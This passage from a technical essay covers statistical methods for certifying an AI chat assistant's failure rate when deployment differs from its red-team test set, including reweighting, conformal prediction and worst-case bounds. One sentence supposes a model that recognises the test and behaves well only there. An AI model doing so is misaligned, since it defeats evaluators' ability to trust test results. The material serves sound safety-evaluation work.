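The developer only needs to know that $g$ exists, not what it is. With 100 features and polynomials of degree up to 4, there are about 4.6 million moments to compare. A computer can calculate that many averages, whereas the known methods for computing discrepancy take exponential time even for simple classes.

The original results cover the following classes, for inputs with $k$ features. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

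| Class of rules | Required T | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin | Centred and scaled, log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve) | Polynomial in $k/\varepsilon$ |
| Any halfspace, with perfect labels | Gaussian | $k^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on bit strings | $k^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
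| Decision trees with $s$ nodes | Uniform on bit strings | $k^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

The paper also covers Boolean formulas of limited depth, and proves that no efficient algorithm exists for some other natural classes. If the region can be any convex set, any algorithm for the task needs at least $2^{0.04k}$ samples from one of the distributions once $k$ is large, which is about a trillion for 1,000 features. The same limit applies to monotone rules, where switching a feature on can never change the label from 1 to 0.

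The required distributions are the main obstacle for the chat assistant. Red-team prompts do not follow a bell curve in any natural set of features. Even if the developer found a suitable set, the algorithm could still reject, since customers' messages differ from the test prompts. The original algorithms could reject after the slightest shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives versions that must accept small shifts. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to predicting numbers. For bounded training distributions, its algorithms' running times match the best known for learning without shift.

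### Algorithms that may reject individual inputs

If only one kind of message in D is unfamiliar, a classifier can abstain on those messages and still be used on the rest. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this, called Rejectron. It trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples from T and takes $n$ unlabelled inputs from D. It then searches the same class of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs, and rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

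The method works because the correct labelling is a possible rival. It agrees with $h$ on the training examples, where $h$ makes no mistakes. If $h$ were wrong on many of the remaining deployment inputs, the correct labelling would disagree with $h$ there, and the search could not have stopped.

For a fixed assistant with a clean test, this means searching for a failure region that contains many customers' messages but no test prompts. In the length example, the developer would have the assistant refuse messages longer than 4,000 words. If the assumption about $F$ is right, the assistant would then never fail on a message it accepts.

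For a class of VC dimension $d$ that contains the correct labelling, and for any T and D, Rejectron's guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. At most $2\varepsilon^*$ of deployment inputs are both accepted and misclassified, and the algorithm rejects at most $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from T, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=10$ and $n=3{,}000$, the limit on errors is 99%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 60 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes, although without shift the error limit scales with $d/n$. A related guarantee holds when an attacker who knows $h$ and the training data chooses the deployment inputs. It covers the batch that the algorithm examines, so the algorithm has to see the attacker's inputs before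 deciding which to reject.

The share of deployment inputs that the algorithm rejects is guaranteed only to be at most $\varepsilon^*+\mathrm{TV}(T,D)$, which includes the distance that nobody can estimate. But the developer can count the rejected messages. A developer whose test stock consists of jailbreak attempts might find that the assistant has to refuse most of its customers.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that if T can be any distribution, an efficient algorithm for either kind of rejection can be converted into an efficient algorithm for the other. An algorithm that rejects all of D has detected a difference from T, so it can be used to guess, slightly better than chance, whether a single input came from D or T. Applying it repeatedly isolates the regions where inputs come mostly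 from D, and the new algorithm rejects only those regions.

The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about T, both tasks are at least as hard for halfspaces as learning rules of the form "any of these combinations of features", a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The researchers avoid this difficulty by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. An assistant's developer can do something similar by writing a prompt, running it and judging the answer.

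Algorithms that reject individual inputs have become much faster under assumptions about T. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) cut the running time for those same rules when T is uniform on bit strings. For a rule with $s$ combinations of $k$ features, the time falls from $k^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $k^{O(\log^2 s)}$. Their method repeatedly removes deployment inputs on which some polynomial, combined with the classifier's own predictions, takes large values much more often than in training.

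The chat assistant can have a valid guarantee and still refuse some groups of users unfairly often. If the test stock contains few prompts in Portuguese, the assistant may refuse most messages from Portuguese speakers while its certified failure rate stays low. Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this kind of imbalance and say it is better to collect more diverse data, even at greater expense. Here, that would mean adding Portuguese prompts to the stock and testing again.

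## Reweighting test results to match deployment

A distance bound adds a penalty for the gap between T and D but leaves the test results unchanged. A developer who knows how the two distributions differ can often do better by weighting each test prompt according to how common it is in deployment relative to the test. Pollsters do the same when they give extra weight to young people's answers because they interviewed too few of them.

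The importance weight of an input is its probability under D divided by its probability under T, $w(x)=D(x)/T(x)$. An input that is twice as common in deployment as in the test has a weight of 2. Since $D(x)=w(x)T(x)$,

$$p_D=\sum_x D(x)q(x)=\sum_x T(x)w(x)q(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[w(x)q(x)].$$

The developer can therefore estimate $p_D$ without running the assistant on any customer messages, by averaging $w(x_i)f_i$ over the test prompts, where $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Any one estimate may be off, but the average of the estimates over all possible tests is exactly $p_D$.

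Reweighting works under two conditions. The first is covariate shift, under which $q$ is the same function in the test and in deployment. The second is overlap, which means that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur under T. If a tenth of customers attach documents and T never includes any, the sum over T leaves out a tenth of deployment, and no weighting of the other prompts can make up for it.

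When a test finds no failures, every $f_i$ is zero, so the weighted estimate is zero for any weights, and the weights affect only the certificate.

### Three attacks among 3,000 prompts

Suppose jailbreak attempts, or attacks for short, make up 0.1% of the developer's stock, and three of the 3,000 test prompts are attacks. In deployment, attacks make up 5% of messages. Suppose also that the attacks and the ordinary prompts in the test are each typical of those in deployment. Each attack then has a weight of 50, and each ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.951.

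People who use importance weights often summarise the damage with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, note that it is approximately $n/\mathbb{E}_T[w^2]$. In the example it is about 880.

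The 0.34% that the zero-failure formula gives for an effective sample size of 880 is not a valid certificate. An assistant that fails on a tenth of attacks and on nothing else has a deployment failure rate of 0.5%, yet it handles three attacks without a failure 73% of the time. The effective sample size describes the noise in a weighted average when failures are unrelated to the weights, but here the failures may all be in the group with the large weight.

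A valid certificate treats the two groups separately and gives each half of the 5% error allowance. With three clean attacks, the failure rate on attacks is at most 70.8%. With 2,997 clean ordinary prompts, the rate on those is at most 0.123%. Then

$$p_D\le 0.05\times70.8\%+0.95\times0.123\%\approx3.7\%.$$

Almost all of the 3.7% comes from the three attacks. A better calculation could not lower it much, because an assistant that fails on 63% of attacks and on nothing else has a deployment failure rate of 3.2% and would pass this test 5% of the time.

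The remedy requires little extra testing. If the developer runs another 297 attacks and finds no failures, the certified bound falls to 0.18%, whereas running another 297 ordinary prompts instead would leave it at 3.7%.

### When it helps to test extra attacks

If the mix is reversed, so that attacks make up 150 of the 3,000 test prompts but only 0.1% of deployment, the effective sample size is about 2,860 and the certificate is 0.13%. The developer loses very little by making attacks fifty times as common in the test as in deployment.

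The benefit appears if attacks become more common. With 95% confidence, both group limits hold, so they give a certificate for every possible mix at once, including one the developer learns about only after release. The table shows the certificate for several clean tests of 3,000 prompts, with the error allowance split equally between the two groups.

| Attacks in the test | Attacks are 0.1% of deployment | 5% | 20% |
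|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19% | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| 150 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.59% |
| 600 | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| 2,850 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The bottom row, which is closest to a typical red-teaming exercise, does badly because its 150 ordinary prompts have to represent at least 80% of what customers send. A test with 600 attacks is close to the best in every column, so a similar mix is a good choice for a developer who doesn't know how often the assistant will be attacked. Extra attacks are also worthwhile if a failure under attack does more harm than other failures, because multiplying a group's share by the harm per failure raises that group's weight.

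None of this protects against a new kind of attack. If someone invents a jailbreak unlike anything in the stock, the attacks in the test are no longer typical of those in deployment, and the limit on that group no longer applies.

### Bounds for arbitrary weights

Often the weights vary from prompt to prompt and there are no neat groups. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a bound that needs only the largest weight $M$ and the average squared weight $d_2=\mathbb{E}_T[w^2]$. For a fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

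$$p_D\le\hat p_w+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p_w$ is the weighted failure rate in the test. The proof observes that each weighted result lies between 0 and $M$ and has a variance of at most $d_2$, then applies Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account. In the example with three attacks, $M=50$ and $d_2\approx3.4$, so the bound is 11.6%. Hoeffding's inequality would give fifty times its usual 2.2%, which is more than 100%.

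Another method, rejection sampling, turns the test into a smaller one that matches deployment. The developer keeps each test prompt with probability $w(x)/M$. The remaining prompts are a random sample from D, so the ordinary formulas apply to them. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines this method with the Clopper-Pearson bound. On average, $n/M$ prompts remain. In the example that is 60 (the three attacks and about 57 ordinary prompts). If none of the 60 produces a failure, the certificate is 4.9%. The developer must make the random selection only once, because repeating it until the result looks good would invalidate the certificate.

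| Method, for three attacks in 3,000 clean prompts | Limit on $p_D$ | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the difference between T and D | 0.10% | No |
| Put the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula | 0.34% | No |
| Bound each group separately | 3.7% | Yes |
| Rejection sampling | 4.9% | Yes |
| Bound of Cortes and colleagues | 11.6% | Yes |

Sometimes there is no largest weight. For example, if T and D are bell curves with the same spread but different centres, the weights grow without limit in one direction. Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound for unbounded weights, provided $d_2$ is finite, but its error shrinks more slowly as the test grows, like $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. For bell curves, $d_2$ is finite only if T's spread is more than about 71% of D's. In their experiment on learning a classifier from weighted examples, the classifier learned fairly quickly when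 T's spread was 75% of D's. When it was 30%, the classifier was still wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 examples. When T is much narrower than D, a few extreme examples get such large weights that they determine the result.

### How the required sample grows

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show how many samples weighting needs in general. The answer depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of D from T, which is the average of $\ln w(x)$ over deployment inputs, measured in nats. When $\ln w(x)$ does not vary too much around that average, a sample of roughly

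$$n\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(D\|T)}$$

is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. A divergence of 10 nats takes about 22,000 test prompts.

Ten nats is not much for text, because small differences add up. Suppose a feature such as "contains a question mark" is present in 50% of test prompts and 72% of customers' messages. That contributes 0.1 nats. A hundred independent features that each shift this much contribute 10 nats, and two hundred contribute 20, which raises the requirement to about 485 million prompts. These prompt counts are order-of-magnitude figures for getting an accurate estimate, and a certificate can require more. With a hundred such features, the largest weight is about $7\times10^{15}$, so the bound of Cortes and colleagues would be useless at any feasible sample size.

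For rare failures, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace D in the exponent with $D_A$, the distribution of deployment inputs that cause failures. In the example with three attacks, if the assistant fails on one particular tenth of attacks, those inputs make up one in 10,000 test prompts. The formula for rare failures then gives a requirement of about 10,000 prompts, which is also how many the developer must run to expect a single failure. Using the overall divergence instead, which is only 0.15 nats, would suggest that hardly any prompts are needed.

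The developer cannot rely on the test sample to show that it is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance calculated from a sample is an unreliable sign of accuracy, and the effective sample size has the same weakness. For the flawed assistant described earlier, messages with attached documents make up one in 100,000 prompts under T and 10% under D, so each has a weight of 10,000. A test of 3,000 prompts from T will probably contain none of them. The prompts it does contain then all have the same weight, 0.9, so the effective sample size is 3,000, the maximum possible. The only sign of a problem is that the weights average 0.9, when true weights average 1 under T. Many methods rescale the weights to add up to 1, which removes that sign.

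### Estimating the weights

So far we have assumed the developer knows the weights. In practice, developers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell test prompts from customers' messages. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being a customer's message, the estimated weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. The developer needs customers' messages for this but doesn't have to judge any answers to them.

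The method breaks down when the classifier distinguishes test inputs from customer inputs too well. If it is certain that an input came from a customer, that input's weight is infinite. The developer can cap the weights, but that changes the quantity being estimated. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a bound whose error term grows in proportion to the largest weight, and notes that capping reduces variability but generally introduces bias. If the developer capped the attack weight at 10 instead of 50, the calculation would describe a deployment in which attacks made up 1% of inputs, and the estimated failure rate could be up to four percentage points too low.

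Estimated weights can also be wrong without being extreme. To account for this, Park and colleagues start from an interval for each weight and take the worst case over all the weights in those intervals, with a separate allowance for the chance that an interval misses the true weight. Valid intervals are hard to obtain and require assumptions about how smoothly the two distributions vary.

Classifiers also usually see an embedding of each prompt rather than the prompt itself. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that weights computed from embeddings correct only for differences that the embeddings capture. They miss facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details of the text that the embedding discards. The ten-token password in the previous section could easily be such a detail. If the omitted information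 also affects failures, the weighted estimate is biased and may be too optimistic.

Lin and colleagues limit this bias to

$$\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu,$$

where $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error when someone predicts failures from the embedding. The other three factors describe how strongly the omitted facts influence failures, how strongly they influence the weights, and how far the two influences go together. Data from the test cannot determine these three, so the developer has to choose plausible values by comparison with facts that are observable.

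After a clean test, the estimate of $\sigma$ is zero, which would wrongly imply no bias. It is safer to use the certificate $p_T\le0.0998\%$, which limits $\sigma^2$ to at most about 0.001. In the example with three attacks, $\sigma\nu$ is then at most 5.8%. Even if the product of the other three factors is only 0.1, the bias could be 0.58 percentage points, nearly six times the original certificate.

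### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) brought importance weights into conformal prediction. In the paper, a score measures how badly an answer fits the model's prediction, and the ordinary cut-off for 90% coverage is the value that 90% of the labelled examples score below.

The weighted version counts example $i$ with weight $w(x_i)$ when it looks for the cut-off. It also adds the new input $x$, whose score is unknown, and treats that score as infinite. The new input's share of the total is

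$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}.$$

If this share exceeds the permitted error rate, the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With the weights from the example, an attack has a share of 1.6%. At 99% coverage the permitted error rate is 1%, so the set for every attack would contain every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features each. They created a shift artificially, so they knew the true weights. The intervals were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On the shifted data, the intervals contained it 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the true weights, and 91.0% with weights from either of two classifiers. Coverage varied more from one trial to the next with weights than it had without a shift,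 because the effective sample size was smaller.

This test favoured estimated weights, because there were only five features and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. For inputs with many features, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest looking for a simpler variable that accounts for the whole shift. If only the mix of languages has changed, for instance, the developer can weight each prompt by its language alone. The division into attacks and ordinary prompts uses the same idea.

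The guarantee has two limits that matter for an AI developer. It is an average over both the labelled examples and the new inputs, so unlike a certificate it has no separate error probability $\delta$. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that it also requires a deployment distribution that does not depend on the labelled data. Attackers who use the published test results to choose their prompts would violate that requirement. The same paper covers an extension in which the new distribution depends on the earlier data in a known way, but a developer will seldom know how attackers choose their targets.

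### An early test on red-team prompts

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) used weighting to bound the toxicity of a chatbot's replies to real red-team prompts. An automatic judge rated toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers had 38,961 red-team prompts without scores and 40,000 scored examples from a general collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. As in the example with three attacks, the scored examples were milder than the prompts the bound had to cover.

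They trained a classifier on about a tenth of the data to estimate an interval for each weight. They used the midpoints of the intervals for rejection sampling, calculated a bound from the examples this kept, and loosened the bound to allow for errors in the weights. They allowed 5% each for an unlucky sample and for wrong weights.

| Median toxicity on red-team prompts | |
|---|---|
| Bound from the general data, without weights | 0.00078 |
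| Bound with weights | 0.01541 |
| Observed on separate red-team data | 0.00083 |

The weighted bound held, but it was almost 19 times the observed value, while the unweighted bound was only 6% too low. On this measure the shift was tiny, and correcting for it loosened the bound far more than the shift required.

Bounding the median also makes this a weak test for safety. A median of 0.015 means that half of the replies are nearly free of toxicity, but the other half could be as toxic as possible without changing it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band, the statistical tool behind this bound, cannot bound very rare failures. Even with 36,000 scored examples drawn directly from the red-team distribution, it would put no limit on the toxicity of the worst 0.6% of replies. Zollo and colleagues present the method as a way to reassure people that a chatbot has been thoroughly vetted, which seems too strong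 for a bound on the median.

Later work has added to the theory, including an analysis of omitted variables, but nobody seems to have used weights to certify a very low rate of harmful answers in deployment. The most informative recent experiment had a more modest goal.

### A changed mix of requests and a changed model

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act on a request only when a confidence score is high enough, and otherwise decline it or pass it to a person. The aim is to certify that at least 90% of the system's actions are right. One experiment used models that sort customers' requests by intent, such as checking a balance. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents the model can assign.

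When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, the old confidence threshold no longer worked. They then compared two kinds of weighting:

| Method, with 30% out-of-scope requests | Actions that were right | Requests acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 75.3% | not reported |
| Rejection sampling with the true weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Weights estimated by a classifier | 86.7% | 68.7% |

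The true weights restored the 90% target, but the system then declined more than half of all requests. With the estimated weights, it acted more often but missed the target. This was a simple shift in which only the shares of two groups changed, so the result is discouraging for attempts to estimate weights for whole conversations.

The researchers also created a conditional shift by turning some confident, correct results into errors without changing the requests. Weighting cannot correct this shift because T and D contain the same inputs, so every weight is 1 and the weighted result equals the unweighted one. Only new labels helped. When the researchers changed 5% of results, a threshold based on fresh labels brought the share of correct actions to 91.3%, and the system acted on 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the method could not certify any threshold, and the system declined every request.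 A monitor that checked a twentieth of the traffic was slow to detect smaller shifts. At 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

A developer can cause a conditional shift just by rewording the instructions to the model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10%. After a switch to a prompt template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate was 20.3%. With a more formal wording of the original template, it was only 7.8%. The developer could not have worked out from the users' questions which change would cause the problem. Resetting the threshold with a few hundred labelled examples from the step-by-step template brought its error rate down to 6.7%.

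### Current uses in evaluating language models

Weighting works best when evaluators know both distributions exactly. Angell and colleagues know both when they weight answers from an unsafe version of a model, because each version assigns a definite probability to every answer, but there is no formula for the probability that customers will type a given prompt.

Some evaluators weight prompts anyway, to save money. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predict how well a model will do on a new programming benchmark by weighting its results on old ones. They fit one statistical model to the old prompts and another to the new prompts, then weight each old result by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give its prompt. For four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, the predicted scores for correct code were off by 1.1 percentage points on average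 and 1.9 at worst. That is accurate enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth building, but not to certify a failure rate of 0.1%. The method also clips extreme weights, so the proof that its estimates are unbiased does not strictly apply to the version they ran.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) more cautiously weight test results by a few labels on each question, such as its subject or difficulty. A company whose customers ask mostly about geometry can give geometry questions more weight to get a score that suits its use. Ratings from language-model judges make the estimate more precise, and errors in those ratings do not bias the estimate for a given subject. The experiments test only the separate scores for each subject or difficulty level, so support for the deployment-weighted score is still only theoretical.

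These methods all need a good description of what users send. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that models tend to perform worse after release as users' prompts become less like the data used to train the models to follow instructions. The study was limited because few public collections record when each prompt was written and by whom. A developer would need the same kind of records to estimate weights for next year's customers.

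When T and D barely overlap, some researchers abandon probability ratios. In a toy experiment in *OTROPE* (2026), almost all the ratios were close to zero and the usual weighted estimates were poor. The paper's alternative method matches the two distributions by moving weight between examples with similar embeddings, and it gave the smallest errors as the shift grew. This method assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes. That assumption is risky for harmful answers, because Angell and colleagues found huge differences in risk between paraphrases.

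## Worst-case bounds over a set of possible deployments

Reweighting requires the developer to know or estimate how common each kind of message will be in deployment. A developer who cannot do that may still be willing to state a limit on how far deployment will differ from the test. The distributions within that limit form an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and the developer certifies the highest failure rate that any of them would produce:

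$$p_{\mathcal U}=\sup_{D\in\mathcal U}p_D.$$

An uncertainty set is usually a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance (the radius) of T. If the certificate for $p_T$ is true, the worst-case bound holds for every D in the ball at once. It therefore holds even if an attacker picks D from the ball after studying the model and the published test results, a choice that would invalidate weighted conformal prediction.

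### Formulas for yes/no failures

Let $p$ be the certified limit on $p_T$, here 0.1%. If the total variation distance between T and D is at most $r$, the worst-case failure rate under D is $p+r$, capped at 100%. This worst case occurs when D puts $r$ less probability than T on inputs that pass and $r$ more on inputs that fail. With $r=5\%$, the bound is 5.1%.

Suppose instead that no importance weight exceeds $G$. Since $p_D$ is the average of $w(x)q(x)$ under T, replacing every weight with $G$ shows that $p_D$ is at most $\min(1,Gp)$. With $G=100$ and $p=0.1\%$, this bound is 10%.

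For a limit $\rho$ on the KL divergence of D from T, imagine that someone records only whether each answer failed. Discarding information cannot increase the divergence, so the problem reduces to two coins, one for each failure rate. The worst-case failure rate is the largest $u$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(u\,\|\,p)=u\ln\frac{u}{p}+(1-u)\ln\frac{1-u}{1-p}\le\rho.$$

A computer can find it by trial and error, and for $\rho=0.1$ it is 3.7%. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proves this reduction to two coins for a broad family of distances.

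More testing helps some of these bounds far more than others:

| Clean test prompts | Limit on $p_T$ | Total variation 5% | Weights up to 100 | KL 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.001% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The best choice of set also depends on the kind of shift. In the next table, the developer has 3,000 clean prompts, and each ball is just large enough to contain the true D.

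| What happens in deployment | Total variation | Weight cap | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers send one type of message that makes up a tenth of the test | 90% | 1.0% | 43% |
| Messages with documents rise from one in 100,000 to 10% | 10.1% | 100% | 19% |
| One jailbreak rises from one in ten million messages to one in 1,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.7% |

A weight cap works well for an assistant sold to a narrow group whose messages the test already covers. It gives no useful bound when a rare message suddenly becomes popular, even if that message remains a tiny share of traffic. Weight caps and KL balls also exclude any deployment containing inputs that T never produces, whereas total variation balls can include such deployments.

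### Covering changes in behaviour

So far the ball has contained distributions of inputs, but a developer can instead define it on pairs of an input and the verdict on its answer. A failure is still an event with some probability, so the formulas stay the same, but the ball now includes conditional shift. Suppose a cabinet reshuffle makes the assistant's answers to 2% of messages wrong while customers keep sending the same messages. The input distribution hasn't changed, but the distribution of pairs has moved by 2% in total variation, so a ball of radius 5% on pairs covers the change.

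This requires a larger radius than covariate shift alone would. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the approach of Cauchois and colleagues for not distinguishing between the two kinds of shift, and gets more efficient results by treating them separately.

Capping the weights on pairs also requires a strong assumption about the model. If the model recognises the test and never fails in it, but fails in 30% of real conversations, the failing pairs have infinite weight. Any finite cap excludes this model. A total variation ball includes it if the radius is at least 30%.

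### Tests on real data

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, wanted a bound for large neural networks that requires no knowledge of their internals. They used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a yes/no failure and a radius $\rho$ that is not too large, the worst-case rate is at most

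$$p+2C\sqrt{p(1-p)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p),\qquad C=\sqrt{\rho^2(1-\rho^2)^2(2-\rho^2)}.$$

With $p=0.1\%$ and $\rho=0.1$, that is 3.0%. Weber and colleagues calculated such bounds at 99% confidence for image classifiers, including one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for two early language models, one classifying Yelp reviews and the other classifying pairs of sentences. They then randomly changed the mix of classes 100,000 times on two of the datasets. The bounds held, but there was a clear gap between them and the observed results, partly because a random change is seldom the worst one.

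The worst case can occur, though. In another experiment, a classifier learned to sort handwritten digits by their colour instead of their shape, and failed when the researchers swapped the colours. If it was always right before the swap and always wrong after it, swapping the colours of a tenth of the digits would produce a 10% error rate. The Hellinger distance between the original and altered data would be 0.23, and the formula gives a worst-case error rate of exactly 10%.

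Cauchois and colleagues applied worst-case bounds to conformal prediction. They tested image classifiers on new versions of the standard test sets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by carefully following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets contained the right answer for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. The shift was therefore large enough to break the guarantee, even though the new images were meant to reproduce T. The robust sets, which used the worst-case bounds, did better on both without becoming much larger.

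In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study how badly a model performs on the worst group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the test population. The evaluator chooses which attributes may define a group, such as age, region or prompt length, but does not have to list the groups. The most cautious choice lets groups depend on both the input and the outcome. For yes/no failures, the worst group's failure rate is then $\min(1,p/\alpha)$, where $p$ is the failure rate over the whole test population. A weight cap of $1/\alpha$ gives the same bound.

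For models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, the prediction loss on the worst 5% of 4,788 patients was up to six times the average. In a second study, four models classified land use in satellite images from before 2014 with about 60% accuracy. One scored best on the worst-group measure, although another had a lower average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, which were not used to compute the measure, the model that scored best on it was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. For images from Africa, the figures were 38% and 31% to 33%.

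The chat assistant's developer would get less from this method. When a test has no failures, the estimate is zero for every group, so the method can't identify a worst group and only the certificate $p/\alpha$ remains.

### Wasserstein sets

Total variation treats a message with one extra comma as an entirely different input. The Wasserstein distance counts it as a small move. It is the smallest average distance that inputs must travel to turn T into D:

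$$W(T,D)=\inf_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}[d(x,x')],$$

where each $\pi$ is a way of pairing test inputs with deployment inputs, and $d$ is a distance between inputs.

A small shift in the inputs is guaranteed to have a small effect on the failure rate only if the chance of failure changes gradually from one input to the next. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) assumes covariate shift and a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the expected loss changes per unit of distance. When the loss counts failures, this gives $p_D\le p_T+L\rho$ for every D within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of T. But if a model always gives the same answer to the same image, its chance of failure jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so no finite $L$ exists. Even for smoother losses, Weber and colleagues note that computing the constant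 exactly is intractable for common networks.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, solve this by adding random changes to every input before the model sees it. Two similar images then become nearly indistinguishable to the model, so their failure rates must be close. If the randomised versions of two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a total variation distance of at most $\psi(d)$, for a concave function $\psi$, then the failure rate rises by at most $\psi(\rho)$. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

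$$\psi(\rho)=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

This is 4 percentage points when inputs move by a tenth of $\sigma$ on average, and 38 points when they move by $\sigma$.

Kumar and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. One version, which gave the model a single random colour channel, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the colour shift was. The method also covers attackers with a limit on the average size of their changes, who may leave resistant images alone and make all their changes to vulnerable ones.

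The evaluator has to choose the distance in advance, which is hard for text. The number of changed words is a poor measure of change in meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a request, while translating it changes every word but preserves the meaning. Distances between embeddings track meaning better but can miss the detail that triggers a failure. Small rewordings can also change the risk substantially. If ten single-word edits produced the 28-point rise in risk that Angell and colleagues found between two wordings of one request, at least one edit added 2.8 points or more. With $L$ at 2.8 points per word, a shift that changes ten words in the average message adds 28 points to the bound.

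Randomising the text does not help much either. Suppose the assistant sees each word with probability $k$ and a blank otherwise. Two messages that differ in ten words look the same unless the assistant sees at least one of those words, so $\psi(10)=1-(1-k)^{10}$. Keeping this penalty to 0.1 points would mean blanking out all but one word in 10,000.

Results for language models therefore rely on narrower assumptions. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) proves Wasserstein bounds for models that satisfy a strong smoothness condition. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify robustness to random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as typos and new formatting. They found that such changes can shift a model's outputs consistently in one direction, so a small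 Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness. They correct for this shift, but their certificates don't cover changes chosen by an attacker, because those aren't random.

*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) studies a detector of machine-written text that compares a score with a threshold. The paper separates cases already close to the threshold from errors caused by the shift itself. The same separation applies to a judge that gives graded scores. If scores move by $\rho$ on average, at most a fraction $\rho/\varepsilon$ can move by more than $\varepsilon$. So $p_D$ is at most that fraction plus the share of test answers that failed or came within $\varepsilon$ of failing.

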